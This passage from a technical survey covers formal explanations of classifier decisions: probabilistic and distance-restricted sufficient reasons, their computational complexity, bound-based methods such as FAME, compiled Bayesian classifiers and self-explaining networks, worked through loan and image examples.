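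An ordinary network's attributes are not already divided into small groups, so Refaeli and colleagues suggest training the network, detecting its most important interactions with a procedure based on Archipelago, and training a sparse model with only those interactions. On Diabetes and Heart Disease, the largest merged groups had only three or four attributes, and the method explained every test case. Accuracy fell from 75.3% to 72.7% on Diabetes and from 86.9% to 83.6% on Heart Disease.

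The guarantees apply to the new model, so a lender could rely on them only if it made its decisions with that model. Results on two datasets with 8 and 13 attributes are also little evidence that larger networks, such as image classifiers that take thousands of pixels as input, have interactions sparse enough for this approach.

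## Guarantees that hold with a given probability

Researchers can weaken the guarantee instead of replacing the model. A strict sufficient reason must hold for every combination of values of the free attributes, so a single rare combination can force the reason to include extra attributes. Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025), in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, give an extreme example, a points system with 1,000 yes-or-no attributes. The first attribute is worth 1,000 points, each of the others is worth one, and the pass mark is 1,250. For an input that has all the attributes, every minimal strict reason consists of the first attribute and 250 others. But if the other 999 are random, each equally likely to be yes or no, about 500 of them will be yes, and only 250 are needed. The first attribute alone therefore preserves the decision with a probability above 0.999999.

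### The definition

Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, defined a weaker kind of reason for such cases. If z is a random input, a set S is a δ-sufficient reason for the decision on a when

P( f(z) = f(a) | zᵢ = aᵢ for every i in S ) ≥ δ.

Some papers call such sets δ-relevant, and others call them probabilistic abductive explanations. For an approval, the left side is v(S) from the SHAP formula, so δ = 1 gives strict reasons as long as every combination of values has nonzero probability.

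When all eight combinations are equally likely, v(S) for the loan applicant with all three advantages is 5/8 for the empty set, 3/4 for {income} and for {debt}, and 1 for every other set. At δ = 0.8, the minimal reasons are {guarantor} and {income, debt}, as in the strict case. At δ = 0.7, they are {income}, {debt} and {guarantor}. At δ = 0.6, the empty set is enough.

*Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) points out that the definition covers both strict reasons and the explanations Anchor searches for. The four values Anchor gave for the pit viper can be a δ-sufficient reason even though the toad shares them, as long as exceptions like this are rare enough.

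Bassan and colleagues use a matching definition for contrastive reasons. A set of attributes is δ-contrastive if the decision changes with probability at least δ when the attributes in the set are random and all others keep their values. For an income in euros, this probability shows what share of possible incomes would reverse a refusal. The definition works less well for yes-or-no attributes. Suppose an applicant with adequate income, high debt and no guarantor would certainly get the loan after finding a guarantor. The set {guarantor} is still only 1/2-contrastive, because a random value leaves the applicant without a guarantor half of the time.

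### Adding the model's own noise

The probability in the definition is taken over the free attributes. The model is still deterministic, so δ-sufficient reasons do not by themselves explain a random decision. To include the model's noise, let q(z) be the probability that the model gives z the decision we want to explain. The condition becomes

E[ q(z) | zᵢ = aᵢ for every i in S ] ≥ δ.

For a deterministic model, q(z) is always 0 or 1, so this definition reduces to the original one. For the lender that approves qualified applicants with probability 0.9 and others with probability 0.2, the left side is 0.2 + 0.7 × v(S), which is 0.725 for {income} and 0.9 for {guarantor}. The value for {income} reflects both uncertainty about the other attributes and the lender's random draw. Learning that the applicant also has low debt would raise it to 0.9, but no set of attributes gives a higher value,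 because the lender's draw would still be random.

### When fixing more attributes weakens the guarantee

Adding an attribute to a strict sufficient reason always leaves it sufficient. This property is called monotonicity, and δ-sufficient reasons do not have it. The table shows the probability of approval for an applicant with adequate income, high debt and a guarantor, again with all combinations equally likely.

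| Attributes fixed | Probability of approval |
|---|---|
| none | 5/8 |
| income | 3/4 |
| debt | 1/2 |
| income and debt | 1/2 |
| guarantor, with or without others | 1 |

Fixing debt lowers the probability from 5/8 to 1/2 because this applicant's debt is high, which counts against approval. At δ = 0.6, the empty set is therefore sufficient, but {debt} is not.

This can make the deletion procedure return a larger set than necessary. Suppose it tests the guarantor first, then income, then debt. With the guarantor free and the other two fixed, the probability is 1/2, so the procedure fixes the guarantor again. It can then free income and debt, since the guarantor alone guarantees approval. It returns {guarantor}, although the empty set qualifies. The procedure kept the guarantor only because high debt was still fixed during that test, and it never tests an attribute twice.

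*On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (Izza, Huang and colleagues, 2022) defines a reason as locally minimal if no single attribute can be dropped from it. The paper presents one deletion pass as a way to find such a reason, but the loan example shows that one pass is not always enough. Repeating the pass until nothing changes does produce a locally minimal reason, and takes at most *n* + 1 passes for *n* attributes.

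A locally minimal reason may still contain a smaller one. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees*, give an example with three yes-or-no attributes. The model outputs yes unless exactly two of them are 1, and the input is (1, 1, 1). The probability of yes is 1 with all three attributes fixed, 1/2 with any one or two fixed, and 5/8 with none fixed. At δ = 0.6, freeing any single attribute lowers the probability below δ, so deletion returns all three, even though the empty set meets the threshold.

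This cannot happen in monotone models such as the loan model, if the free attributes are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. Suppose a set qualifies and so does a smaller part of it. If one of the extra attributes counts against the decision, like high debt, freeing it cannot lower the probability, so the set still qualifies without it. If all the extra attributes support the decision, adding them to the smaller set never lowers the probability, so the larger set still qualifies with any one of them missing. Deletion can continue in both cases. Arenas and colleagues conclude that repeated deletion finds a subset-minimal reason for any monotone model, and does so in polynomial time if a program can quickly count how many completions the model approves.

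### How hard the general problem is

To find a short δ-sufficient reason, a program has to choose a set of attributes and check whether fixing them makes the decision likely enough. This check belongs to the class PP, which contains questions such as "Do more than half of all completions lead to approval?" NPᴾᴾ contains the problems that a program could solve by guessing an answer and checking it, if it could look up the answers to PP questions. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that deciding whether a δ-sufficient reason with at most k attributes exists is NPᴾᴾ-complete for logical circuits when δ is at least 1/2 and below 1. NPᴾᴾ contains Σ₂ᵖ, the class of the corresponding problem for strict reasons, so weakening the guarantee does not make the problem easier in theory.

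Sampling makes the probabilities much easier to handle. About 26,500 random completions are enough to estimate a probability to within 0.01 with 99% confidence, however many attributes the model has. The estimate is inconclusive only when the true probability is very close to δ, and Wäldchen and colleagues argue that such cases hardly matter because the choice of δ is somewhat arbitrary.

But choosing the set remains hard. Listing all d attributes gives a reason at most d times as long as the smallest, and Wäldchen and colleagues show that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee much better unless P = NP, even if it may ignore the cases close to δ. They replace each variable in a logical formula with a group of attributes and treat the variable as true only if every attribute in the group is 1. All attributes are 1 in the input to be explained, so fixing a whole group makes its variable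 true. Leaving a large group free makes its variable almost certainly false. Choosing which groups to fix therefore amounts to choosing truth values for the formula. The model outputs yes if the formula is true or if a separate, much longer block of attributes contains only 1s. If the formula is satisfiable, fixing some of the groups is enough. Otherwise, a reason has to fix almost the whole block.

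In a decision tree, a program can calculate the probabilities exactly by counting the completions that reach each leaf. In the loan tree that tests the guarantor, then income, then debt, fixing income as adequate leaves four completions. The two with a guarantor are approved, as is the one with no guarantor but low debt, and the fourth is refused, so the probability of approval is 3/4. Yet Arenas and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds smallest δ-sufficient reasons for trees, whatever the fixed value of δ. The same is true of subset-minimal δ-sufficient reasons when δ is part of the input. Subset-minimal strict reasons for trees can be found in polynomial time, so the weaker guarantee is harder to compute here.

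The second proof is about whether part of a given set preserves the decision with at least the same probability as the whole set. Arenas and colleagues turn a list of logical conditions into a tree whose probability of outputting yes equals the expected share of conditions that hold. They show that it is NP-hard to decide whether freeing some variables can keep this share at least as high. The problem is easier for trees in which every subtree shares only a few attributes with the rest, because a program can then process the subtrees almost separately.

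The distribution can also be a fixed list of recorded cases. A program can then calculate the probability for any model by checking the matching records, but Bassan and colleagues show that finding a subset-minimal reason for a single decision is still NP-hard for neural networks and tree ensembles. The next section covers averages over all inputs, which remain monotone.

### Measured sizes

Izza and colleagues measured how much the weaker guarantee shortens explanations in practice. They assumed that the attributes are independent and that all values of each attribute are equally likely. For decision trees, they compared deletion with a solver that finds the smallest reason. The table gives the average number of attributes in the smallest reasons.

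| Dataset | δ = 1 | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 6.8 | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| Dermatology | 4.4 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Chess endgames (kr-vs-kp) | 4.8 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Letter recognition | 8.2 | 8.0 | 7.7 |
| Soybean | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.1 |
| Spambase | 7.4 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Texture | 6.2 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

On Spambase, a spam-detection dataset, accepting reasons that hold with a probability of 0.95 halved their length. On the other six datasets, it shortened them by less than one attribute on average. Strict reasons for trees are already fairly short because they never need an attribute outside the path that the input follows.

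Deletion took about 0.01 seconds or less per explanation, while the solver took up to 18 seconds on average. The reasons from deletion were almost as short as the smallest ones, and in every test at least 96% of them were subset-minimal. So the failures of monotonicity that make the problem hard in theory seem to have been rare in these trees.

The savings were larger for some naive Bayes classifiers, which add up evidence from each attribute as if the attributes were independent within each class. On a mushroom dataset with 23 attributes, strict reasons contained 10.7 attributes on average. Izza and colleagues shortened those with more than seven attributes, using δ = 0.95, and the average fell to 5.1. On lending data with nine attributes, they used decision diagrams, which are like trees except that branches can merge. The smallest reasons had 8.0 attributes at δ = 1, 7.8 at 0.95 and 7.2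 at 0.9, so applicants would still have had to read through most of the attributes.

Izza and colleagues also ran Anchor on the trees, with a target probability of 0.95 and data from the same uniform distribution. On Spambase, its explanations averaged 28 attributes and took 835 seconds each, and fixing those attributes preserved the decision with an average probability of only 0.653. Explanations found by deletion averaged 3.8 attributes and preserved the decision with an average probability of 0.965. However, Anchor treats the model as a black box, while the deletion program uses the tree's structure to calculate the probability exactly.

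### Linear models

For linear models, ranking the attributes by how much they support the decision finds the smallest strict reasons. The same ranking works for probabilistic guarantees if every free attribute is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Subercaseaux and colleagues prove that fixing the first k attributes then preserves the decision with at least as high a probability as fixing any other k attributes.

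In one example, five attributes contribute 5, 3, 2, −1 and −1 points compared with their opposite values. With nothing fixed, the probability of the same decision is 1/4. Fixing the first attribute raises it to 1/2, fixing the first two raises it to 7/8, and fixing the first three raises it to 1. The worst pair to fix is the last two, which gives a probability of only 1/8.

The probability itself remains intractable to calculate exactly, even for linear models, so Subercaseaux and colleagues allow δ to vary slightly. Their algorithm picks a random threshold between δ − ε and δ + ε, then uses binary search to find the shortest part of the list that reaches it, estimating each probability by sampling. A random threshold is unlikely to fall so close to one of the true probabilities that sampling fails to show which is higher. With probability at least 1 − γ, the result is a smallest reason for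 the chosen threshold. The running time grows roughly in proportion to d/(ε²γ²) for d attributes.

A lender that has promised a probability of at least 0.95 can have the algorithm pick a threshold between 0.95 and 0.96. An applicant who prefers a shorter explanation can use a range from 0.94 to 0.95 instead. The result will be no longer than the smallest reason for 0.95, and it may be much shorter. Subercaseaux and colleagues also show that slightly raising the threshold can multiply the length of the smallest reason by almost the square root of d.

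Allowing δ to vary does not make it easier to find short reasons for decision trees efficiently. Subercaseaux and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Alexander Kozachinskiy, which implies that every polynomial-time algorithm for trees sometimes returns reasons almost d times as long as necessary, unless satisfiability is much easier than researchers believe.

The method for linear models handles only yes-or-no attributes. Subercaseaux and colleagues say that it already takes a lot of computation with 500 attributes, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.01. Their formula then requires more than a hundred million samples at each step of the search. A lender that asked for a reason that holds with probability 0.9 might still get one that holds with probability 0.8.

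The ranking also depends on equal chances. Suppose a lender scores applicants on two attributes, worth three and two points, and requires five points to pass. If 99% of applicants have the three-point attribute and 50% have the two-point one, fixing the three-point attribute gives a 0.5 probability of passing, while fixing the two-point one gives 0.99. Subercaseaux and colleagues expect that unequal chances will require new techniques.

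### The choice of distribution

A strict reason depends on which inputs are possible, but not on how common they are. A δ-sufficient reason can change with the population even if the model stays the same. Suppose that having low debt is independent of having a guarantor among applicants with adequate income. If 90% of these applicants have low debt and 50% have a guarantor, the loan model approves 95% of them, so {income} is a 0.95-sufficient reason. If only 10% have low debt and 10% have a guarantor, the model approves 19% of them.

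Most of the experiments and proofs use the uniform distribution, which is easy to calculate with but rarely resembles real inputs. In an image, for example, uniformly random values turn the free pixels into noise. A reason that holds with probability 0.95 for such images could hold much more or much less often for photographs.

Recorded cases are more realistic, but a long list of attributes may match very few of them. If the applicant's own record is the only match, the calculated probability is 1, even if the model would decide differently for other applicants who share the listed values. Correlations in real data can also make an attribute the model ignores count as a reason. If a lender's model uses only debt, and 95% of applicants with adequate income have low debt, {income} is a 0.95-sufficient reason for an approval.

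### What a 95% guarantee tells an applicant

Subercaseaux and colleagues describe a bank customer who asks for a 0.95-sufficient reason for a refusal. The reason lists a few of the customer's attributes, and the bank would refuse 95% of applicants who share those values, if the distribution used to calculate that figure matches the bank's applicants. The 95% does not measure how confident the model was or how likely it is that the listed attributes caused the refusal.

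The exceptions may also be easy to identify. In the population where the loan model approves 95% of applicants with adequate income, the other 5% are exactly those with high debt and no guarantor. Anyone who knows they are in this group can be certain of refusal. An approved applicant who relies on the 95% figure, gives up their guarantor and takes on high debt will lose the approval.

A 95% guarantee is more informative when the decision is rare. If a lender approves 96% of all applicants, the empty set of attributes is a 0.95-sufficient reason for every approval. If it approves 10% of all applicants but 95% of those with a guarantor, {guarantor} is highly informative. An applicant therefore also needs to know the overall approval rate.

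Izza and colleagues criticise methods such as Anchor because the same explanation can fit both an approved and a declined loan application, so it does not show why the lender declined one of them. This is also true of any δ-sufficient reason whose probability is below 1. The advantage of a δ-sufficient reason over Anchor's explanations is that a program can calculate its probability exactly and so guarantee a limit on the share of exceptions. That limit is little help to a declined applicant who has all the values listed in the explanation of someone else's approval, since only attributes missing from the list can explain the difference.

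## Cheaper guarantees from smaller regions, approximate checks and whole-model explanations

A δ-sufficient reason tolerates exceptions anywhere, as long as they are rare. A guarantee can also allow no exceptions at all but cover only inputs that are close to the actual one. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, define reasons of this kind. A set S is a distance-restricted reason for the decision on a, with radius ε, when

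for all x with ‖x − a‖ ≤ ε: if xᵢ = aᵢ for every i in S, then f(x) = f(a).

The distance ‖x − a‖ can be the largest change in any attribute, the total of all changes, or the number of attributes that differ. Experiments on images mostly use the largest change, so every pixel outside S can vary a little at the same time.

An input within the radius that gets a different decision is called an adversarial example. Many programs already search for such inputs or prove that there are none, and Huang and Marques-Silva use them for the checks in the deletion procedure. Each check frees one attribute and tests whether an adversarial example exists with the fixed attributes unchanged. This takes at most one query per attribute, and the hitting-set relation between sufficient and contrastive reasons still holds. The approach was attractive for its speed, since in 2023 exact logical methods could explain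 networks with a few tens of neurons, while tools for finding adversarial examples were improving quickly.

### When the radius is too small

In Huang and Marques-Silva's main example, the model outputs 1 if 0 < x₁ < 2 and 4x₁ ≥ x₂ + x₃, and the input is (1, 1, 1). Without a radius, a sufficient set must include all three attributes. They show that x₁ alone is sufficient when the total change is at most 1. The same calculation for other radii gives the following results.

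| Largest total change allowed | Minimal sufficient reason |
|---|---|
| up to 0.5 | the empty set |
| above 0.5 and up to 2 | {x₁} |
| above 2 | {x₁, x₂, x₃} |

The empty set is sufficient exactly when there is no adversarial example within the radius, so the more robust a model is, the less its explanations contain. For the loan applicant with adequate income, low debt and a guarantor, suppose the distance is the number of attributes that differ. With a radius of 1, the explanation is empty, because no single change would lead to refusal. With a radius of 2, the reasons are again {guarantor} and {income, debt}.

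A larger radius never makes an insufficient set sufficient, but it can raise or lower the number of minimal reasons. Huang and Marques-Silva give an example in which the number falls, although they state that it never does as the radius grows. The model in the example has two attributes, both equal to 1. At a radius of 0.5, the decision changes only if both attributes move, so fixing either one is sufficient and there are two minimal reasons. At a radius of 1, moving either attribute alone can change the decision, so the only minimal reason contains both.

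The radii used for images are usually tiny. *FAME* uses 0.05 for handwritten digits and 0.01 for traffic signs in its experiments. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a change of 0.01 is about 2.5 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, which nobody would notice. The guarantee doesn't cover images in which a black pixel turns white. It identifies which pixels to keep fixed so that no small change to the others alters the network's answer. This is useful to someone worried about noise or tampering, but much less useful for explaining why the network recognised a stop sign.

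### A joint budget for free attributes

Even within a small radius, exact checks become too slow for larger networks, and deletion must finish each check before starting the next. *FAME*, published in March 2026, addresses both problems with an approximate check that can free hundreds of attributes at once. The check approximates the network with a model in which the effects of separate attributes add up, as in the additive networks discussed earlier.

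The first step computes bounds. For every neuron, a method called linear relaxation-based perturbation analysis finds two linear functions of the input, one that is never above the neuron's value in the region and one that is never below it. If c is the predicted class and i is any other class, the result is an inequality of the form

score of i − score of c ≤ wᵢ · x + bᵢ for every x in the region.

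The right-hand side has to stay at or below zero for the prediction to be safe. Suppose it equals −Bᵢ at the actual input, so that Bᵢ is the budget for class i. Freeing attribute j can raise it by at most cᵢⱼ, which is the size of the attribute's weight multiplied by the largest change allowed in the harmful direction. A program can free all the attributes in a set A together if

Σ over j in A of cᵢⱼ ≤ Bᵢ for every class i other than c.

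The budget works like the spare points in the loan model's points system. The check would be exact for a linear model, but for a neural network the bound usually overestimates how much freeing an attribute could change the output. The program may therefore keep an attribute it could have freed, but it never frees one wrongly.

The second step frees as many attributes as the budgets allow. With two classes, the program can start with the attributes that use the least budget. With more classes, each attribute uses a different amount of each rival class's budget, and finding the largest set that fits is NP-hard. As a shortcut, *FAME* finds the largest share of any budget that each attribute would use, then picks the attribute for which this share is smallest. In the paper's example, the budgets are 10 and 20, and three attributes use 2 and 8, 7 and 4, and 3 and 3. Their largest shares are 40%,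 70% and 30%. The program frees the third attribute and then the first, which together use 5 and 11. Freeing the second would raise the first total to 12, over its budget of 10, so that attribute stays fixed. In the experiments, this shortcut was about ten times as fast as an exact optimiser in a single round and kept fewer than nine extra attributes on average.

Bounds that allow every attribute to vary are often so loose that they leave no budget. In the third step, the program therefore assumes that at most m attributes vary, which tightens the bounds but limits it to freeing at most m attributes. It tries different values of m and keeps the largest set of attributes it can free. It then treats those attributes as free, recomputes the bounds with up to m more varying, and repeats this until it can free no more. On one digit network, this repetition shortened the average explanation from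 190 pixels to 122. Finally, the program tests the remaining attributes one at a time with the same kind of bounds.

The result is sufficient within the radius but may contain unnecessary attributes, which an optional exact stage removes. This stage first frees one more attribute and runs adversarial attacks. An attack that changes the decision proves that the attribute has to stay. VeriX+ then checks the remaining attributes with Marabou, an exact verifier. It tests blocks of attributes with joint queries and splits a block in half if the block fails the test. VeriX+ can also produce explanations on its own and was the strongest competitor for *FAME*.

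### How much of the image remains

The table compares VeriX+ with *FAME*, with and without the exact stage. Each entry gives the average number of attributes in the explanation and the average time in seconds.

| Network | VeriX+ alone | *FAME* without exact stage | *FAME* with exact stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 in 13.9 s | 225 in 8.8 s | 224 in 13.7 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 in 56.7 s | 122 in 5.6 s | 114 in 33.8 s |
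| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 in 56.2 s | 333 in 5.3 s | 333 in 9.3 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 in 185.0 s | 322 in 7.4 s | 322 in 138.1 s |

On the convolutional network for traffic signs, *FAME* was 25 times as fast as VeriX+ and its explanations were slightly shorter, even though only VeriX+ guarantees that no attribute is superfluous. This is possible because minimal reasons can differ in length. The exact stage added more than two minutes without shortening the explanations. On the fully connected network for traffic signs, *FAME* was also faster, but its explanations were longer.

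These networks are small. The fully connected ones have two hidden layers of 10 neurons, and the largest convolutional one has about 1,100 neurons. The traffic-sign networks distinguish only the 10 most common of 43 sign types. The averages also leave out images with no adversarial example within the radius, whose explanations would have been empty.

The explanations are also too long to use as lists. In the 784-pixel digit images, 225 pixels make up 29% of the image and 122 make up 16%. For traffic signs, 322 attributes make up about a third of the image if each pixel counts as one attribute, and about a tenth if its three colour values count separately. A person can look at the pixels as a highlighted area instead, but then has to guess what they have in common.

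The hardest test used a radius of 2/255 and ResNet-2B, a network with five convolutional layers that classifies photographs of 1,024 pixels. Its developers had trained it to resist adversarial examples. Exact methods ran out of time or memory. One round of *FAME* freed an average of only 5.5 pixels, because bounds get looser with every layer. Repeated tightening freed an average of 476 pixels and took about 32 minutes per image on a powerful graphics processor. For the full procedure, which also tests the remaining pixels one by one, the paper reports an average of 241 free pixels. An extra step cannot reduce the number of free pixels, so the two averages cannot come from the same runs. The explanation kept more than half of the photograph by the first average and more than three quarters by the second.

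### Approximate checks before exact ones

Approximate bounds can also save time without weakening the guarantee. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) uses them to avoid some calls to an exact solver and to simplify the rest. The attributes can still vary over their whole range, and the explanations are the same as those from the 2018 method of Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva.

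The bounds are intervals. The paper's example is a network with two inputs, x₁ between 0 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.5. Its two hidden neurons compute relu(x₁ + x₂) and relu(x₁ − x₂), and its two outputs are the sum and the difference of these. For the input (0.7, 0.2), the outputs are 1.4 and 0.4, so the network predicts the first class. If x₂ is free, the first output lies between 1.1 and 1.7 and the second between 0.4 and 1.0. These intervals do not overlap, so the program can leave x₂ free without calling the solver. If x₁ is free instead, the intervals overlap and the program has to call the solver. x₁ must stay fixed, because the two outputs are equal when x₁ is 0.

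Interval arithmetic often gives intervals that are too wide because it doesn't account for neurons sharing inputs. Over the full range of inputs, the first output cannot exceed 1.4, but interval arithmetic gives a maximum of 1.7. It adds the highest values of the two hidden neurons, even though one requires x₂ = 0.5 and the other requires x₂ = 0.2. Using separate copies of a shared attribute, as in the previous work on interactions, causes the same kind of error.

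Intervals that overlap still help the solver. A neuron whose input is certain to be positive is just a weighted sum, and one whose input is certain to be negative always outputs zero. In both cases, the program can drop the yes-or-no variable that records the sign of the input. This removed roughly half to two thirds of these variables in most of the networks tested.

The average time per explanation fell from 19.5 seconds to 2.1 on a network with six layers of 12 neurons that reads small images of digits. The new method was slower on some smaller networks. On one with four layers of eight neurons and 784 inputs, the total time for 20 explanations rose from 1,456 seconds to 2,444. The paper describes the additional work as minimal overhead, which seems inconsistent with its results. On its largest network for 784-pixel images, solver time fell from 9,152 seconds to 0.13, but the total fell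 only to 2,513, so almost all of the remaining time was spent outside the solver.

### Reasons for the whole model

The methods so far explain one decision at a time. Bassan and colleagues found in February 2026 that some explanations of a model's behaviour as a whole are much easier to compute. Their definition draws a random input x and then a second input z that has the same values as x on the attributes in S. The set S is δ-sufficient for the whole model when

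E over x of P( f(z) = f(x) | zᵢ = xᵢ for every i in S ) ≥ δ.

In the loan example, the left-hand side is the probability that two random applicants with the same values for the attributes in S get the same decision. This probability has the following values when all eight combinations are equally likely.

| Attributes in S | Probability of the same decision |
|---|---|
| none | 17/32 |
| income, or debt | 9/16 |
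| income and debt | 5/8 |
| guarantor | 13/16 |
| guarantor and one other | 7/8 |
| all three | 1 |

At δ = 0.8, the only minimal reason is {guarantor}. At δ = 0.6, {income, debt} is minimal too.

The probability never falls when S gains an attribute. For a single decision it can fall: fixing high debt lowered one applicant's probability of approval from 5/8 to 1/2. To see why averaging prevents this, take a group of applicants with the same values on S, and let p be the share that the model approves. Two random members get the same decision with probability p² + (1 − p)². One more yes-or-no attribute splits the group into two parts that contain shares P₁ and P₀ of its members and have approval rates g₁ and g₀. The probability of the same decision then rises by

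2P₁P₀(g₁ − g₀)²,

which cannot be negative. For example, the model approves 3/4 of applicants with low debt and 1/2 of the others, so adding debt to the empty set raises the probability by 2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × (1/4)² = 1/32, from 17/32 to 18/32. Bassan and colleagues prove the same for attributes with many values, for more than two classes, and for any distribution, including those with dependent attributes.

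Because the probability never falls, one deletion pass finds a subset-minimal reason. If the distribution is a fixed list of recorded cases, the program runs the model once on each record and then compares pairs of records that match on S. This takes polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time. With 10,000 records, each test compares at most about 50 million pairs.

This is fast because the program never checks what the model would do with an applicant who is not in the records. As a result, if no two records have the same income, {income} has a probability of 1 even if the model ignores income. Similarly, a few pixels could single out every image in a dataset. The method is therefore meaningful only if many records share the same values, for example because the attributes are broad bands.

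Finding a subset-minimal reason for a single decision of a neural network stays NP-hard when attributes outside the reason take their values from recorded cases. Bassan and colleagues prove this with only one record. Every attribute is 1 in the input to be explained and 0 in the record, so attributes in the reason stay at 1 and the rest become 0. The network outputs yes if a logical formula is true for these values or if all attributes are 1. The proof assumes that setting every variable to 1 does not make the formula true, since otherwise the formula is already known to be satisfiable. A set smaller than the full one then preserves the yes exactly when some choice of values makes the formula true, so an algorithm that found subset-minimal reasons quickly would also solve the satisfiability problem quickly.

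The two results are not fully comparable, because the hardness proof combines values from the input and the record, which creates inputs that are not in the data, while the fast method for whole models uses only recorded inputs. The comparison is clearer for decision trees with independent attributes, where both ways of calculating give the same result. A program can compute the whole-model probability by going through pairs of leaves, so finding a subset-minimal reason takes polynomial time, while the corresponding problem for single decisions is NP-hard.

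Finding the smallest whole-model reason is harder, but some approximations have guarantees. A program can start from the empty set and keep adding the attribute that helps most. The result for contrastive reasons over recorded cases is longer than the smallest reason by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of records. The bound is weaker for sufficient reasons because an attribute can add more once others are fixed. In the loan model, debt adds 1/32 on its own, 1/16 once income or the guarantor is fixed, and 1/8 once both are. Both bounds assume that attributes are independent, which is rarely true of real records.

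Whole-model reasons are useful to an auditor who wants to know which attributes the lender's decisions mostly depend on, but they give a particular applicant little information. The 13/16 for {guarantor} is an average of 1 for people with a guarantor and 5/8 for people without one, and most people who want an explanation for a refusal don't have a guarantor. Requiring δ = 1 does not help, because the only minimal reason then contains every attribute that ever affects a decision, which may be all of them.

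### Compiling a classifier once

A lender with thousands of decisions to explain might prefer to do the slow computation once. Shih, Choi and Darwiche did this in 2018 by converting whole models into diagrams. Zhang and Darwiche (2026), in *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers*, present a much faster conversion that also handles more than two classes. It applies to Bayesian network classifiers, which use a graph of probabilistic dependencies to find the most probable class.

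For each class, it produces a circuit of ANDs and ORs that is true for exactly the inputs in that class. The parts joined by an OR never share an attribute. The loan model's formula, (income AND debt) OR guarantor, already has this form. To explain the approval of an applicant with adequate income, high debt and a guarantor, a program puts "false" in place of every condition the applicant does not meet. The formula becomes (income AND false) OR guarantor, which simplifies to guarantor. This takes one pass through the circuit, so the time grows in proportion to the circuit's size.

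The restriction on ORs is essential. The formula (debt AND guarantor) OR (NOT debt AND guarantor) means the same as "guarantor". But for an applicant with low debt and a guarantor, the replacement would leave "debt AND guarantor", in which debt is unnecessary.

The pass produces the complete reason, from which a program can work out the minimal sufficient and contrastive reasons. A similar pass produces the general reason, which can contain ranges of values. With several classes, the circuits can also answer more specific questions. In Zhang and Darwiche's example, a patient with high blood pressure, a normal heart rate and a positive scan gets a diagnosis of disease type 2. Normal blood pressure would have changed the diagnosis to type 1. One possible change that would have led to type 0 is a low heart rate together with blood pressure that is not high.

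The new method saves time by classifying inputs before considering all their attributes. It fixes some attributes and looks at the hidden variables that connect them to the rest. If a class is less probable than the same other class for every value of those variables, the remaining attributes cannot reverse their order, so the method skips them.

Zhang and Darwiche tested the new method on 554 problems with up to 30 attributes and a four-hour limit on each. It solved 492, while the earlier method solved 166. Four hard problems with 22 attributes took the earlier method three to eight hours and the new one 12 seconds to 32 minutes. One of the resulting circuits has 2,453 nodes and represents the decisions on more than four million combinations of attributes.

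Compilation keeps the full guarantee for every possible input but is less general. The time it takes can grow exponentially with a measure of how densely the variables depend on one another, and the experiments use at most 30 attributes, far fewer than an image has.

### Networks that report their own reasons

Another option is to train a network to output a reason along with each prediction. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) give the network a second output that scores every attribute between 0 and 1. The attributes that score at least 0.5 form the reason. During training, the network processes each input twice, the second time with altered values for all attributes outside the reason. Training rewards a correct prediction, the same prediction both times, and a short reason.

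The kind of sufficiency the network learns depends on how the values are altered. They can be replaced with a fixed value such as black, with random values, or with the result of an adversarial attack within a given radius. The table shows results for images attacked with a radius of 0.12 and for text with words replaced by a neutral mask symbol. The fourth column gives the share of test cases in which the prediction stayed the same.

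| Task | Network | Share of input in the reason | Prediction unchanged | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | fully connected | 1.4% | 99.3% | +0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | ResNet18 | 13.0% | 90.4% | −1.96% |
| ImageNet photographs | ResNet50 | 0.5% | 80.9% | −4.7% |
| Film reviews | BERT | 29.0% | 98.1% | −0.89% |
| Relations between sentences | BERT | 39.0% | 95.9% | −0.32% |

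Each explanation takes a thousandth of a second or less, because the model produces it along with the prediction. On ImageNet, Anchor took about two minutes per explanation. Its explanations held up more often, in 88.9% of cases, but covered 20% of the image. Training takes at least twice as much computation as usual, and much more when it includes adversarial attacks.

These reasons have no formal guarantee. On ImageNet, the attack changed the prediction in almost one case in five, and in the other cases a stronger attack might have succeeded. The results also depend on how the rest of the input is altered. When random words rather than mask symbols replaced the rest of a film review, the reason had to contain 49.7% of the text, and the prediction stayed the same in 95.7% of cases.

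The 1.4% for digits is about 11 pixels, compared with 122 for *FAME* on its convolutional digit network, even though the radius is more than twice *FAME*'s. But the networks differ, and training against attacks tends to make a network more robust. A fully robust network needs no fixed pixels, so a short reason may partly reflect the network's resistance to small changes.

A verifier could supply the missing guarantee with a single query that checks the set the network has already proposed. But even one exact query may be infeasible for a network of BERT's size. The largest network for which *FAME* obtained guarantees was ResNet-2B, and exact verification had already failed on that network.
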